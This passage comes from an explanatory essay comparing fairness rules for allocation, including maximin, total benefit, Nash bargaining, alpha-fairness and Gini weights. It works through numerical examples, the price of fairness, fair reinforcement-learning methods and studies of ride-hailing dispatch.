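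A planner who wants to ignore unaffected people could add the square roots of everyone's utilities. This also favours the worse-off, but the ranking can depend on where zero is set. The utilities (1, 9) score 4 and (4, 5) score 4.24, so the planner prefers the second pair. Adding 100 to every utility changes the scores to 20.49 and 20.44, so she now prefers the first. An income of zero has a clear meaning, but the zero on Ana's utility scale was just her worst evening. Someone would have to justify that choice before using the formula.

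*Rawls versus Bentham* also shows that rules can combine some of the concerns behind the two principles. Total benefit can violate one of the paper's equity conditions, and maximin can violate two others, which are about transfers between people, but some rules satisfy all three.

### Deciding before or after the uncertainty ends

Total benefit and maximin also react differently to uncertainty. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos (2023), in *A Story of Consistency*, show that the two rules share several features. Both always choose something, ignore names, select from the outcomes that everyone likes best when there are any, and satisfy a form of continuity. The rules differ in how they apply to a choice between policies when, for example, nobody knows tomorrow's weather. Suppose dry and wet weather are equally likely, and two policies give Ana and Ben these utilities:

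| Policy | Dry | Wet | Average | Each driver's worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 and 10 | 10 and 2 | 6 and 6 | 2 and 2 |
| Y | 1 and 20 | 20 and 1 | 10.5 and 10.5 | 1 and 1 |

Maximin picks X in both dry and wet weather, but picks Y when we apply it to the averages. Total benefit picks Y in either weather and on average, but picks X when we apply it to the worst cases. An operator who thinks that the best policy in every kind of weather must also be best on average therefore has to reject maximin. An operator who knows nothing about the probabilities and plans for each driver's worst case has to reject total benefit. Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos prove that, among rules with the shared features, only total benefit is always consistent when we use averages, and only maximin is when we use worst cases.

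They also prove that no rule with these features is always consistent when people disagree about the probabilities. Suppose policy P gives Ana 0 and Ben 5 in dry weather, and Ana 5 and Ben 0 in wet weather. Policy Q gives Ana 4 and Ben 0 in dry weather, and Ana 0 and Ben 4 in wet weather. P has the higher total benefit in either weather. But if Ana is 90% sure it will be dry and Ben is 90% sure it will be wet, each expects 0.5 from P and 3.6 from Q, so both prefer Q. This shouldn't worry an operator much, because Ana and Ben can't both be right about the weather and the operator can use a forecast.

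Myerson found a related difference in the timing of decisions. Suppose Ana lives north of a river, Ben lives south of it, and they share 12 hours of subsidised driver time next week. A coin toss will decide which side has roadworks. Each hour is worth 1 unit of utility to the person on the side without roadworks and half a unit to the other.

Under total benefit, the city gives all 12 hours to the person on the clear side. Each person expects 6 units before the toss, whether the city chooses the division then or waits. If the city waits and then applies equal gains, the person on the clear side gets 4 hours and the other gets 8, so each gains 4 units. But if it applies equal gains to their expected utilities before the toss, it can promise all 12 hours to whoever ends up on the clear side. Each then expects 6 units instead of 4, so both benefit from an early decision.

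Equal gains therefore fails the timing condition that led Myerson to total benefit, but it meets his weaker condition that nobody should expect to lose from an early decision. His second theorem shows that only equal gains and total benefit meet this weaker condition while also never passing up an improvement for everyone and never changing their choice when an unchosen option is removed. A blend that meets the last two conditions must therefore sometimes leave someone expecting to lose from an early decision.

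The planner could also judge a policy both before and after the uncertainty ends. D’Aspremont and Gevers describe a proposal by Ben-Porath and colleagues to average the two judgements. Take the earlier coin tosses for Ana's and Ben's evenings, with a good evening worth 1 and a bad one 0, and a planner who uses maximin:

| Arrangement | Average of the lowest utility after the toss | Lowest expected utility before the toss | Average of both |
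|---|---|---|---|
| Ana always has the good evening | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides who has it | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A coin toss gives it to both or neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If we judge the arrangements only after the toss, the first two are equally good, even though the coin toss gives Ben a chance. If we judge them only beforehand, the last two are equally good, even though one of them guarantees an unequal result. Averaging the two judgments ranks all three the way many people would. D'Aspremont and Gevers doubt that any single method can do this.

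### Nash's bargaining solution

John Nash's 1950 bargaining rule comes closer to satisfying all three principles. It selects the outcome with the largest product of people's gains over what they would have without an agreement. Lloyd Shapley and Menahem Yaari pointed out that if people can choose from a full range of compromises, we can rescale their utilities so that this outcome gives everyone the same gain and also maximizes the total gain.

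Ruth and Omar provide an easy check. With x dollars each, her utility is 2√x and his is √x, and both start from zero. If Ruth gets x of the $100, the product of their gains is

2√x · √(100 − x)

which is largest when x is 50. Her gain is then 14.1 and his is 7.1. If we double Omar's utilities, both gain 14.1, for a total of 28.3. With the doubled scale, the earlier 80/20 and 20/80 divisions each have a total of only 26.8. The equal division therefore maximises the total, equalises the gains and, because both start from zero, satisfies maximin as well.

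When the product of their gains is largest, any small change that raises Ruth's gain by 1% must lower Omar's by at least 1%, because otherwise the product would rise. We can choose the scales so that both gains equal 1, which makes 1% the same amount for each of them. No small change can then raise the total, and if a full range of compromises is available, no large change can either.

But this agreement depends on scales chosen to produce it. On the original scale, Ruth was twice as well off as Omar with the same amount of credit. Doubling his utilities removes that difference, although he can still travel only a quarter as far as she can. If the original scale compared their well-being accurately, the new one doesn't. If their well-being can't be compared, Nash's rule has the advantage of not needing a comparison, since multiplying one person's gains by a constant never changes the result.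 The rule is more convincing as a way for two people to reach a deal than as evidence that the deal is fair.

The result also fails for a short list of options. In the first table, the products of the gains are 5 for O1, 100 for O2 and 27 for O3, so Nash's rule picks O2. Dividing the second and third groups' gains by 10 makes the gains under O2 equal, but O2's total gain is then 3, compared with 5.2 for O1 and 3.6 for O3. No rescaling of these three options can make O2 satisfy both principles.

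Nash's rule meets Myerson's two other conditions, so it must sometimes fail the timing condition. Suppose a coin toss decides what Ana and Ben can have. After heads, the best available arrangement gives Ana 3 and Ben 1. After tails, they can divide 4 units as they like. If they wait for the toss, Nash's rule gives each of them 2 after tails, so Ana expects 2.5 and Ben 1.5. If they decide in advance, it gives Ana 1 and Ben 3 after tails, so each expects 2, which is half a unit less for Ana than if they wait. The equal-gains rule meets the timing condition, but only because, if they wait, it limits Ana to 1 after heads, when she could have 3 without leaving Ben with less.

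### Conflicting fairness measures for risk scores

A better-known impossibility result concerns predictions. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) and *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) proved that some fairness measures for risk scores can't all hold when an outcome is more common in one group than in another, unless the predictions are perfect. Suppose a company predicts which drivers will quit, and 50 of 100 drivers in one group will do so, compared with 20 of 100 in another. In both groups, its system flags 80% of the drivers who will quit, and 80% of the drivers it flags do quit. It therefore flags 40 quitters and 10 others in the first group, and 16 quitters and 4 others in the second. A driver who will stay has a 20% chance of a false flag in the first group (10 out of 50) but only a 5%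 chance in the second (4 out of 80). This conflict follows from the counts of correct and incorrect predictions, even if nobody compares the drivers' well-being or decides what to do with the flags. Maximin, total benefit and equal gains instead differ on who should benefit, so even a perfect prediction of every driver's utility wouldn't settle the choice between O1, O2 and O3.

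## Formulas that blend fairness with total benefit

An operator who finds both maximin and total benefit too extreme can use a formula that lies between them. Economists and engineers have proposed several, and most contain one number that sets how much priority the worse-off receive. Choosing that number is a moral decision, so the operator should understand its effect first.

### Alpha-fairness

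The economist Anthony Atkinson used the best-known of these formulas in 1970 to measure income inequality. In 2000 Jeonghoon Mo and Jean Walrand used the same family to share capacity in communication networks. It scores an outcome as

W = Σ uᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α), or W = Σ log uᵢ when α = 1

where uᵢ is the utility of person i, Σ means adding over everyone, and α is zero or more. At α = 0 the score is total benefit. At α = 1 it ranks outcomes by the product of people's utilities, as Nash's rule does when everyone starts from zero. As α grows without limit, the ranking approaches maximin.

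Under this formula, a small gain to someone with utility u counts in proportion to 1/u^α. If Ruth is twice as well off as Omar, one more unit of utility for him counts as much as 2^α units for her. That is one unit at α = 0, two at α = 1 and four at α = 2. An operator can therefore choose α by deciding how much utility she would take from someone twice as well off to give one unit to the worse-off person.

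The city's $100 of travel credit shows the effect. With x₁ dollars Ruth has a utility of 2√x₁, and with x₂ dollars Omar has √x₂. In the best division, one more dollar adds the same amount to W whoever gets it. For Ruth, a dollar adds 1/√x₁ units of utility, and each unit counts for 1/(2√x₁)^α. For Omar, a dollar adds 1/(2√x₂) units, and each counts for 1/(√x₂)^α. Setting the two products equal and rearranging gives

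x₁/x₂ = 4^((1−α)/(1+α))

| α | Credit for Ruth and Omar | Utilities | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (total benefit) | $80 and $20 | 17.9 and 4.5 | 22.4 |
| 1 (Nash) | $50 and $50 | 14.1 and 7.1 | 21.2 |
| 2 | $39 and $61 | 12.4 and 7.8 | 20.3 |
| No limit (maximin) | $20 and $80 | 8.9 and 8.9 | 17.9 |

Going from total benefit to maximin moves $60 from Ruth to Omar, about $41 of it by the time α reaches 2. A small change in α shifts the split a lot when α is near zero but very little when α is above 10.

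With a short list of options, the choice instead changes abruptly as α increases. Of the three dispatching changes O1, O2 and O3, O2 (11, 40, 60) scores highest at α = 0 and α = 1, and O1 (15, 31, 51) scores highest at α = 2, with the switch at about α = 1.25. O3 (13, 33, 53), which raises each group's utility by 3, doesn't score highest at any α, because the formula is based on each group's final utility rather than its gain. If the operator uses the gains instead, O2 still scores highest at α = 0 and α = 1, but O3 does at α = 2. She therefore has to decide what the formula measures as well as how large α should be.

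She also needs a meaningful zero. Adding 100 to everyone's utility can reverse the ranking, as the earlier example with square roots showed (a sum of square roots is alpha-fairness with α = ½). When α is 1 or more, any policy that leaves someone at zero scores minus infinity. If one driver logs on for ten minutes and earns nothing, the formula ranks all the policies that leave her at zero equally. Engineers often add a small constant to avoid this, but the choice of constant affects the result. At α = 1, raising a driver from 0 to 1 adds 4.6 to the score if the constant is 0.01, and only 0.7 if it is 1.

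### Weights by rank

The generalised Gini welfare function avoids the problem with zero by weighting people according to their rank. It lists utilities from the worst-off person up and multiplies them by weights that fall along the list:

W = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + wₙu₍ₙ₎

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, u₍₂₎ is the next lowest, and w₁ is the largest weight. Equal weights give total benefit, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. With weights of 3, 2 and 1, O2 wins with 173, while O1 and O3 both score 158. With weights of 7, 2 and 1, O1 beats O2 by 218 to 217. O1 beats O2 whenever the first weight is more than 2.25 times the sum of the other two. O3 can't win under any weights that decrease from the worst-off person to the best-off.

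In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies*, Siddique and colleagues choose this function because it meets three requirements. The score rises when someone gains and nobody loses, and it doesn't depend on who has which utility. The score also rises when utility moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their positions (the Pigou-Dalton principle). Total benefit fails this last requirement because such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged. Alpha-fairness meets all three for any finite α above zero.

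Alpha-fairness takes account of the size of the gaps between people, while Gini weights depend only on their rank. Suppose three drivers earn $10, $99 and $100, and we treat dollars as utility. With Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1, an extra dollar for the driver on $99 counts twice as much as one for the driver on $100, despite the $1 gap. An extra dollar for the driver on $10 counts only one and a half times as much as one for the driver on $99. Under alpha-fairness with α = 1, the two better-paid drivers get almost equal weight, and the driver on $10 gets about ten times as much as either. That seems closer to what most people mean by priority to the worse-off. But Gini weights still work when drivers make a loss after costs, and alpha-fairness doesn't.

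### Thresholds and floors

John Hooker and H. Paul Williams proposed a different compromise in 2012, with decisions about health care in mind. Their rule favours the worst-off person until this costs other people too much, and then switches to total benefit. If m is the lowest utility and Δ is the threshold, the score is

W = n·m + Σ max(0, uᵢ − m − Δ)

after dropping a constant that doesn't affect the ranking. Anyone within Δ of the worst-off person counts as if they had only that person's utility. Beyond Δ, every further unit counts in full. When Δ is 0 the score is total benefit, and when Δ exceeds every gap between people it is maximin. O2 wins when Δ is 20, by 71 to 61 for O1, while O1 wins when Δ is 40, by 45 to 42.

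Δ is in units of utility, so an operator may find it easier to discuss than α. However, the rule doesn't always produce a compromise. When Ruth and Omar share the credit, any Δ below about 4.5 gives her $80 and any Δ above it gives her $20. No threshold gives them $50 each. The score can also fall after a transfer that most people would welcome. With a Δ of 10, utilities of 0, 5 and 30 score 20. Moving 3 units from the best-off person to the middle one makes them 0, 8 and 27, and the score falls to 17. The middle person is still within 10 units of the worst-off person, so the gain doesn't count.

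A guaranteed floor is simpler. The operator rules out every option that leaves someone below a fixed level and maximises the total among the rest. If the city guarantees Ruth and Omar a utility of 6 each, Omar gets $36 and Ruth $64, for utilities of 6 and 16. The total is 22, only 0.4 below the maximum. A floor below 4.5 would change nothing, since Omar already gets that much when the city simply maximises the total. The city can't guarantee both of them more than 8.9, so a floor of 10 would rule out every division.

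Among the three dispatching changes, a floor of 10 selects O2, a floor of 12 selects O3 and a floor of 14 selects O1. O1 and O3 both meet the floor of 12, and O3 is selected because its total is larger, not because its gains are equal.

Floors are easy to explain and enforce, and groups in laboratory experiments often choose them. Their weakness is that priority changes abruptly at the floor. With a floor of 12, lifting one driver from 11.9 to 12 takes priority over any benefit to anyone above the floor, but her next unit counts no more than a rich driver's. Rawls's objection that people would argue endlessly about where to set the minimum applies here too, though they could argue just as long about the value of α.

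### The moral case for priority

Alpha-fairness has a philosophical counterpart in prioritarianism, which Derek Parfit set out in a 1991 lecture. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Mathematically, they add up a concave function of each person's utility, so each further unit of a person's utility adds less to the total than the one before.

Prioritarianism differs from caring about equality. Suppose a company cut the pay of all its better-off drivers until they were as badly off as the poorest. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to admit that the result is better in one respect, but a prioritarian doesn't, because nobody gained. Her concern for a driver depends on how that driver is doing, not on the gap between that driver and others. Gini weights therefore aren't prioritarian, since a driver's weight can change when somebody else gets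 richer.

In 2009 Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve objected that prioritarians misjudge choices that affect only one person. For example, Ana might choose between a certain utility of 10 and a coin toss that gives her 1 or 25. Her utilities come from the gambles she would accept, so she prefers the toss, which averages 13. A planner who scores outcomes by the square root of utility gives the certain option 3.16 and the toss an average of (1 + 5)/2 = 3, so he would refuse Ana the gamble she wants even though there is no one else to be fair to.

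The planner could avoid this by averaging Ana's utility first and then taking the square root. The toss would score √13, or 3.61, so he would allow it. But like a planner who applies maximin only before a toss, he would ignore inequality that is certain to follow. A toss that gave 25 to either Ana or Ben and 1 to the other would score the same as giving each of them 13.

The objection is strongest when utilities are measured from Ana's choices between gambles, because they already reflect her dislike of risk and the square root makes the planner more cautious still on her behalf. If the numbers measured well-being differently, the planner could at least argue that a bad outcome gives Ana a stronger claim on his help. Either way, a designer who uses a concave formula has to decide whether to apply it before or after averaging, and the same decision arises again in training.

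### The price of fairness

Any rule other than maximising total benefit may give up some of that total. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) measured this loss as a share of the largest possible total. One of their motivations was air traffic. In bad weather, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to reschedule flights and decide which airlines bear the delays. Such delays cost American passenger airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had designed schedules to minimise the total cost. Most of these schedules were still unused, ostensibly because some airlines would have been worse off than under existing practice.

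For n people, the most that fairness can cost is

under Nash's rule: 1 − (2√n − 1)/n

under maximin: 1 − 4n/(n + 1)²

For two people, these come to 8.6% and 11.1%. This assumes that everyone has the same highest achievable utility and that the set of achievable utilities is convex, meaning that if two outcomes are possible, everything on the straight line between them is possible too.

Maximin's loss of total benefit reaches its limit when, for example, two drivers can have any utilities on the line from (0, 1) to (1, ½). Total benefit picks (1, ½), which adds up to 1.5. Maximin picks (⅔, ⅔), which adds up to 1.33, or one ninth less. Nash's rule picks (1, ½) here, so it gives up none of the total. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) notes that the earlier work considered the Nash bound specifically for perfect-square numbers of people, such as 4 or 9. Two isn't a perfect square,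 and a direct calculation puts the worst two-person loss under Nash's rule at about 6.7% instead of 8.6%. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) reports exact bounds for any number of people, including people with different maximum utilities.

Ruth and Omar don't meet the first assumption, because Ruth would get a utility of 20 from the whole $100 and Omar would get only 10. Maximin reduces their total utility by 20%, well above 11.1%, while Nash's rule reduces it by 5%. Without convexity, almost all of the total can be lost. If the only options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0.1, 0.1), maximin selects the last, and the total is 98% lower than with either of the others.

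The limits on the loss also rise quickly with the number of people. For 100 drivers, they are 81% under Nash's rule and 96% under maximin. These are worst cases, and Bertsimas and colleagues cite problems in which fairness causes no loss. A company would learn more by calculating the loss from its own records than by relying on the formula.

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended the analysis to every value of α and also measured what the worst-off lose when α is too low. In the worst case, the share of the maximum total that alpha-fairness preserves shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−α/(1+α)), and the worst-off person's utility, as a share of what maximin would give, shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/α). If the number of drivers, n, grows 64-fold, then at α = 1 the guaranteed share of the total falls to about an eighth of what it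 was, and the worst-off driver's guaranteed share falls to about a sixty-fourth. At α = 2, the share of the total falls to about a sixteenth and the worst-off driver's share to about an eighth.

They suggest that managers use such curves to choose one α and keep it for all their decisions. In air traffic, they think competing airlines would be unlikely to accept a balance that changed with each day's data. Keeping one α is also good advice for a dispatcher, because an operator who can choose a new one every Friday can pick it to justify what she already wanted to do.

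One simple method is to average the outcomes chosen by maximizing total benefit, Nash's rule and maximin. Under the same convexity assumption, the average achieves at least a third of the best possible score on each of the three criteria, but it may be wasteful. For Ruth and Omar, averaging gives utilities of 13.7 and 6.8, while giving them $50 each would produce 14.1 and 7.1, which is better for both.

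### Training a system on a concave formula

Like the Chebyshev formula, a concave formula has to apply to totals, so a system that learns step by step needs the totals so far as input. Siddique and colleagues give an example with Gini weights of 0.8 for the lower total and 0.2 for the higher. Two users have received 10 and 0 so far. One action would give them 0 and 10 more, and the other would give them 5 more each. If the formula is applied only to these new amounts, the first action scores 2 and the second scores 5. If it is applied to the resulting totals, the first action scores 10, with totals of 10 and 10, and the second scores 7, with totals of 15 and 5.

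The system can learn the right choice if its state includes the running totals and its reward is the change in the welfare score after each action. The score for (10, 0) is 2, so the reward is 8 for the first action and 5 for the second. Over the whole period, these rewards add up to the final score minus the initial one. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this method.

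However, it optimises average welfare, which can differ from the welfare of average returns. Of the three policies that earned drivers and company (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), tossing a coin between the first two gives average returns of (5, 5), which have a Gini score of 5. But each outcome of the toss scores only 2, so the average score is 2. The (4, 4) policy scores 4 on both measures. The coin toss therefore maximises the welfare of average returns, while the (4, 4) policy maximises average welfare.

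Siddique and colleagues say their goal is the welfare of average returns and that the average of the scores can't guarantee fairness. But their theorem gives the average of the scores, and they treat the two as equivalent, when they are equivalent only if nothing is random. As with the company's nightly coin toss, the better target depends on how often the same people face the risk. The welfare of averages is reasonable for drivers who work hundreds of shifts, but not for a rider who needs one trip to hospital.

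*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) had already applied maximin to language models, for cases where people disagree about which answers are better. A reward learned from their pooled judgements mostly reflects the majority, so the method learned separate rewards for groups with different preferences and trained the model to raise the lowest group score. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for alpha-fairness and other concave formulas. It learns from a fixed set of records, without trying out new policies in the world, and aims to maximize the welfare of average returns.

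FairDICE turns the concave formula into a weighted sum whose weights change during training. Each objective's weight is the slope of the formula at that objective's current average. With α = 1, the weight is one divided by the average, so an objective that averages 2 gets half the weight of one that averages 1.

Fixing the final weights in advance wouldn't ensure a fair result. In an example from Kim and colleagues, one action yields (1, 4) and another (3, 1). Under Nash's rule, the system chooses the first 58% of the time, for averages of 1.83 and 2.75. The corresponding weights are 0.55 and 0.36. With these weights, both actions score exactly 2, so every mixture of them ties and the weighted sum gives the system no reason to choose the fair mixture.

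FairDICE breaks the tie by penalising departures from the recorded behaviour. If the records contain the first action 70% of the time, the system chooses it 66% of the time instead of 58%. The penalty makes the best policy unique, and optimising with the right fixed weights would also find it. However, if the records are biased, the penalty moves the policy towards that biased behaviour.

In the first test, a system moved through four rooms with three goals and earned a point on a different objective at each goal. It learned from 300 random runs. One of the measures, Jain's index, is 1 when all objectives score equally and one third when a single objective gets all the points.

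| Policy | Total | Jain's index |
|---|---|---|
| Random behaviour in the records | 0.024 | 0.710 |
| Trained for total benefit | 0.086 | 0.500 |
| Trained for Nash's rule | 0.082 | 0.996 |

Training for Nash's rule made the objectives almost equal and reduced the total by about 5%. Kim and colleagues also tested five simulated robot tasks with two objectives each. FairDICE matched or beat the Nash scores that earlier methods reached after searching 30 settings of the weights. In randomly generated problems, higher values of α often kept the total high as well. They attribute this to the concave formula, which reduces the incentive to stray from the records for a large return. The method doesn't work for formulas that aren't concave, such as Hooker and Williams's.

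*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies* presents a method for finding a set of fair policies for users who want different weights. Siddique and colleagues compared three versions of the method. The first applies Gini weights to estimates of future reward, the second also includes the running totals of reward, and the third also chooses actions at random. They tested the three versions on protecting sea otters and the abalone the otters eat, collecting resources on a small grid, and showing adverts for seven products. All three achieved higher welfare scores than the existing methods, and the third usually did best.

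The last version also had the highest hypervolume in all three tests, although hypervolume doesn't measure fairness. On the grid, it scored 24.4 against 17.5 for the best existing method. With the otters, it scored 2.91 against 2.82. With the adverts, it scored 10.62 against 10.55, but the results there varied between runs by far more than that difference. The paper also claims that the best policy under Gini weights always has the highest score under some fixed weighted sum. This is true only if the system can mix policies at random. Without mixing, it fails in the ride-hailing example, where (4, 4) has the best Gini score of the three policies but no fixed weights select it.

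Siddique and colleagues also tried to make an existing policy fairer without retraining it, which takes a lot of computation. In *Inference-Time Policy Alignment*, a separate network takes the running totals as input, rates how much each action would help fairness and adjusts the policy's probabilities. For example, suppose a policy takes two actions 80% and 20% of the time, and the network rates them −1 and 1. Multiplying the probabilities by e⁻¹ and e and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 35% and 65%.

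This protected the weaker species best in the otter test. It did much less in a test with four crops that regrow at different speeds. The table shows the results for PPO, a common training algorithm:

| Method | Total harvest | Least-harvested crop | Most-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the total | 700 | 0.01 | 700 |
| Same policy, adjusted afterwards | 804 | 0.03 | 724 |
| Trained on Gini weights | 483 | 52 | 203 |

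Siddique and colleagues describe the adjusted policies as both fair and efficient. The higher total is impressive, but a policy that harvests almost none of one crop isn't fair by their definition. In their four-room test, the least-collected resource averaged 0.22 after the adjustment and 57 with Gini training. One likely reason is that the network learns mostly from the original policy's behaviour, which contains few examples of collecting the neglected resources. Gini training wasn't reliable either, since it left the least-harvested crop at 0.05 or less with two other algorithms.

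### When a ride count becomes a person

These experiments test whether a system can balance several totals, but they don't address whether each total belongs to anyone. If a simulated farm neglects its wheat, for example, nobody is wronged. A designer who puts company earnings, driver earnings and ride numbers into a fairness formula treats each of them as if it were a person with a claim to fair treatment.

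The results can be absurd. Of the four policies P1 to P4, maximin picks P3. The ride count is the lowest of the three figures under every policy, so it takes the place of the "worst-off person", and P3 has the most rides. If the accounts are in thousands of dollars, the company's earnings become the lowest figure and maximin picks P2, the policy with the 45% commission.

Nash's rule doesn't depend on the units, but it does depend on the list of parties. Suppose fares total $3,000 an hour and the commission doesn't affect ridership or the number of drivers. If the company is one party and all the drivers together are another, the product of their earnings is largest when each gets half, so the rule picks a 50% commission. If the designer lists the 100 drivers separately, it picks 1/101, or about 1%, which would probably bankrupt the company. Neither figure shows which commission is fair. To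 find that out, the designer would need each driver's pay and each rider's waits and fares, and would have to replace the company with the owners and staff who depend on it.

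## What ride-hailing studies found about revenue, pay and service

Researchers can use records of individual pay and waiting times to measure how much helping one group harms another. Most have done this in simulations based on past taxi trips. Lyft tested its dispatch system on real riders and drivers, and found that revenue and service both improved.

### Lyft's field trial

In 2021 Lyft compared its reinforcement learning dispatcher with its existing one across most of its markets. Azagirre and colleagues couldn't assign half the users to each system, because both halves would have shared the same streets. If the new dispatcher spread drivers better across a city, riders assigned to the existing one would have benefited too, and the comparison would have missed part of the effect.

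Instead, Lyft switched whole regions back and forth between the two systems. In a simplified version, a random draw decides which system runs in a given hour, the other runs in the next hour, and the order is reversed the following week. This way, both systems are tested in the same hours of the week, such as the Monday morning rush. The team discarded the data from around each switch. Most measures took two or three hours to settle, so measuring the full effect required blocks of more than four hours.

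With the new dispatcher, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%, which would take a share of 10% down to 8.7%. Cancellations by riders fell by 3% and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year.

Everyone can gain because long pickups take time that drivers could spend carrying passengers. A driver whose trips last 15 minutes can complete three an hour if each pickup takes 5 minutes, but only two if it takes 15. Long pickups also leave fewer drivers free, which makes the next pickups longer. Researchers call this spiral a wild goose chase. The company and its drivers lose fares, and riders wait longer. The spiral is most likely when drivers are scarce, as they were when Lyft developed the system during the pandemic.

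Azagirre and colleagues call their result a rare improvement of the whole Pareto front. They write that a change more often helps one measure and hurts another. For example, a dispatcher that waits longer before matching can find shorter pickups, but riders wait longer to learn whether a car is coming.

This suggests interpreting the other studies by whether the old dispatcher was wasting drivers' time. While there is waste, a better dispatcher can raise revenue, pay and service together. Once the waste is gone, the system is on the Pareto front, and any further gain for one group has to come from another. It can be hard to tell whether any waste remains. Lyft had refined its old dispatcher for years and still found room for improvement.

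The trial provides much less evidence about who gained. Azagirre and colleagues report better earning opportunities for drivers but give no figure for their pay. Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a “Win-Win-Win”* (2023) quotes co-author Sébastien Martin as saying "There is literally no downside" and mentions "a corresponding increase in drivers' earnings", also without a figure.

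The published results can't support a claim that strong, because they don't show how Lyft and its drivers divided the extra money, whether hourly pay rose after the cost of running a car, or whether some drivers and neighbourhoods lost out. Some drivers could lose out because the dispatcher uses earnings estimates for an average driver, so it treats a driver who has made $200 today the same as a nearby driver who has made $20. Total pay could rise while the second driver's pay fell.

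### The cost of helping the worst-paid driver

Lesmana, Zhang and Bei (2019), in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing*, measured that kind of difference in a simulation. They used taxi trips within Manhattan between 5 and 7 pm in May 2013. They calculated a driver's utility from a trip as its length in seconds minus the time spent driving to the pickup, and added this to the utility the driver had already accumulated. They then compared the matches that produced the largest total utility with those that gave the worst-off driver the most utility.

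Their method also allows compromises. It starts from the matches with the largest total, finds a driver below a chosen minimum and gives her the trip she would have had under maximin. If another driver loses that trip, he gets his own maximin trip, and so on until no one else is left without a trip they had.

The first test covered a single batch of requests, under conditions chosen so that fairness would greatly reduce total utility. It had 20% more cars than requests, and a sixth of the drivers started with much lower earnings than the rest. Switching from maximizing total utility to maximizing the lowest driver's utility (maximin) raised the lowest utility from 51 to 328 and reduced the total by less than 6%, although in theory the loss could have exceeded a third.

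The 6% figure slightly understates the loss, because the total includes what drivers had earned before the batch, which no match could change. Suppose drivers had already earned 300 units each on average and the batch added 700. A loss of 6% of the total would then be 60 units, or 8.6% of the 700 that the dispatcher could influence.

In the second test, 2,000 cars all started with zero earnings and worked for the full two hours. Averaged over ten days, even the fairest setting lost almost nothing. Lesmana and colleagues explain that past earnings grow large compared with the earnings from any one trip, so each new batch can change the total only slightly.

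Another possible reason is that the two comparisons used different baselines. The single-batch result was compared with the largest possible total, so any different total had to be lower. The two-hour result was compared with a dispatcher that handled each batch separately, without considering where its cars would be needed next. That dispatcher may have fallen short of the Pareto front, which would leave room to help the worst-paid drivers without lowering the total.

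The simulation's set-up also made fairness easier to achieve. Lesmana and colleagues placed the cars near demand and removed up to 4% of requests because their destinations were too far from other pickups. Cars stayed put until they received another request, so a driver taking one of those trips could have been stranded. Real drivers who end up in such places are among those most likely to be badly paid.

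### Fairness over a month

*Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets* (Sühr, Biega and colleagues, 2019) starts with a month of 2016 records from a taxi company in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs. The company sent the nearest free taxi to each customer, and its drivers were busy only about 20% of the time. The lower-earning half of drivers received 28% of the income, while the top fifth received 40%.

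They then simulated other ways of matching the same jobs. Their central idea was to judge fairness over weeks. If a driver does badly today, the dispatcher can make it up to her later, when a suitable customer is nearby, instead of sending her across the city now. They tried to equalise either drivers' total earnings or their hourly earnings on the platform. In the table below, driver earnings are the distance driven with passengers minus the distance driven to reach them, and the inequality index is zero when all drivers earn the same in total.

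| Matching rule | Total driver earnings | Total pickup distance | Inequality index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest driver first | baseline | baseline | 0.137 |
| Worst-off driver chooses first | −41% | +190% | 0.001 |
| Shortest pickups in each batch | +1.0% | −4.6% | 0.139 |
| Half the weight on equal hourly earnings | +1.0% | −4.4% | 0.133 |
| All the weight on equal total earnings | +0.3% | −1.3% | 0.119 |
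| All the weight on equal hourly earnings | −2.7% | +12.8% | 0.369 |

Letting the worst-off driver choose first almost eliminated inequality but nearly tripled the distance to customers. The median driver's earnings fell by 38%, so most drivers would probably have preferred the unequal system. Drivers who worked longer also earned less per hour, because the rule compared total earnings and kept sending trips to those who had worked little.

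In the last row, a rule meant to equalise hourly earnings made total earnings far more unequal and hourly earnings even more unequal. The rule compared each driver's hourly average with the highest that any driver had reached. Someone who took one good trip and logged off could set a target that nobody else could meet. A $20 trip raises the hourly average by $10 for a driver who has worked two hours, but by only 50 cents for one who has worked 40. The system therefore gave most trips to newcomers, and long-serving drivers got almost nothing.

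Two of the rules that took account of drivers' pay beat the company's method on all three measures, but part of the gain came from better matching. Minimising pickup distance alone across each batch already raised earnings and shortened pickups. Compared with that rule, putting half the weight on equal hourly earnings lowered inequality by about 5%, made pickups 0.2% longer and lowered drivers' total earnings by 0.04%. Putting all the weight on equal total earnings lowered inequality by about 14%, made pickups 3.4% longer and lowered total earnings by 0.7%. Measured against this more efficient baseline, then, reducing inequality conflicted slightly with total earnings and pickup times.

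Sühr and colleagues warn that even these results may be too favourable. Under the fairer rules, drivers happened to end up closer to later customers, which might not happen with other data. The simulated drivers and passengers also accepted every match.

### Why equal pay can mean lower pay

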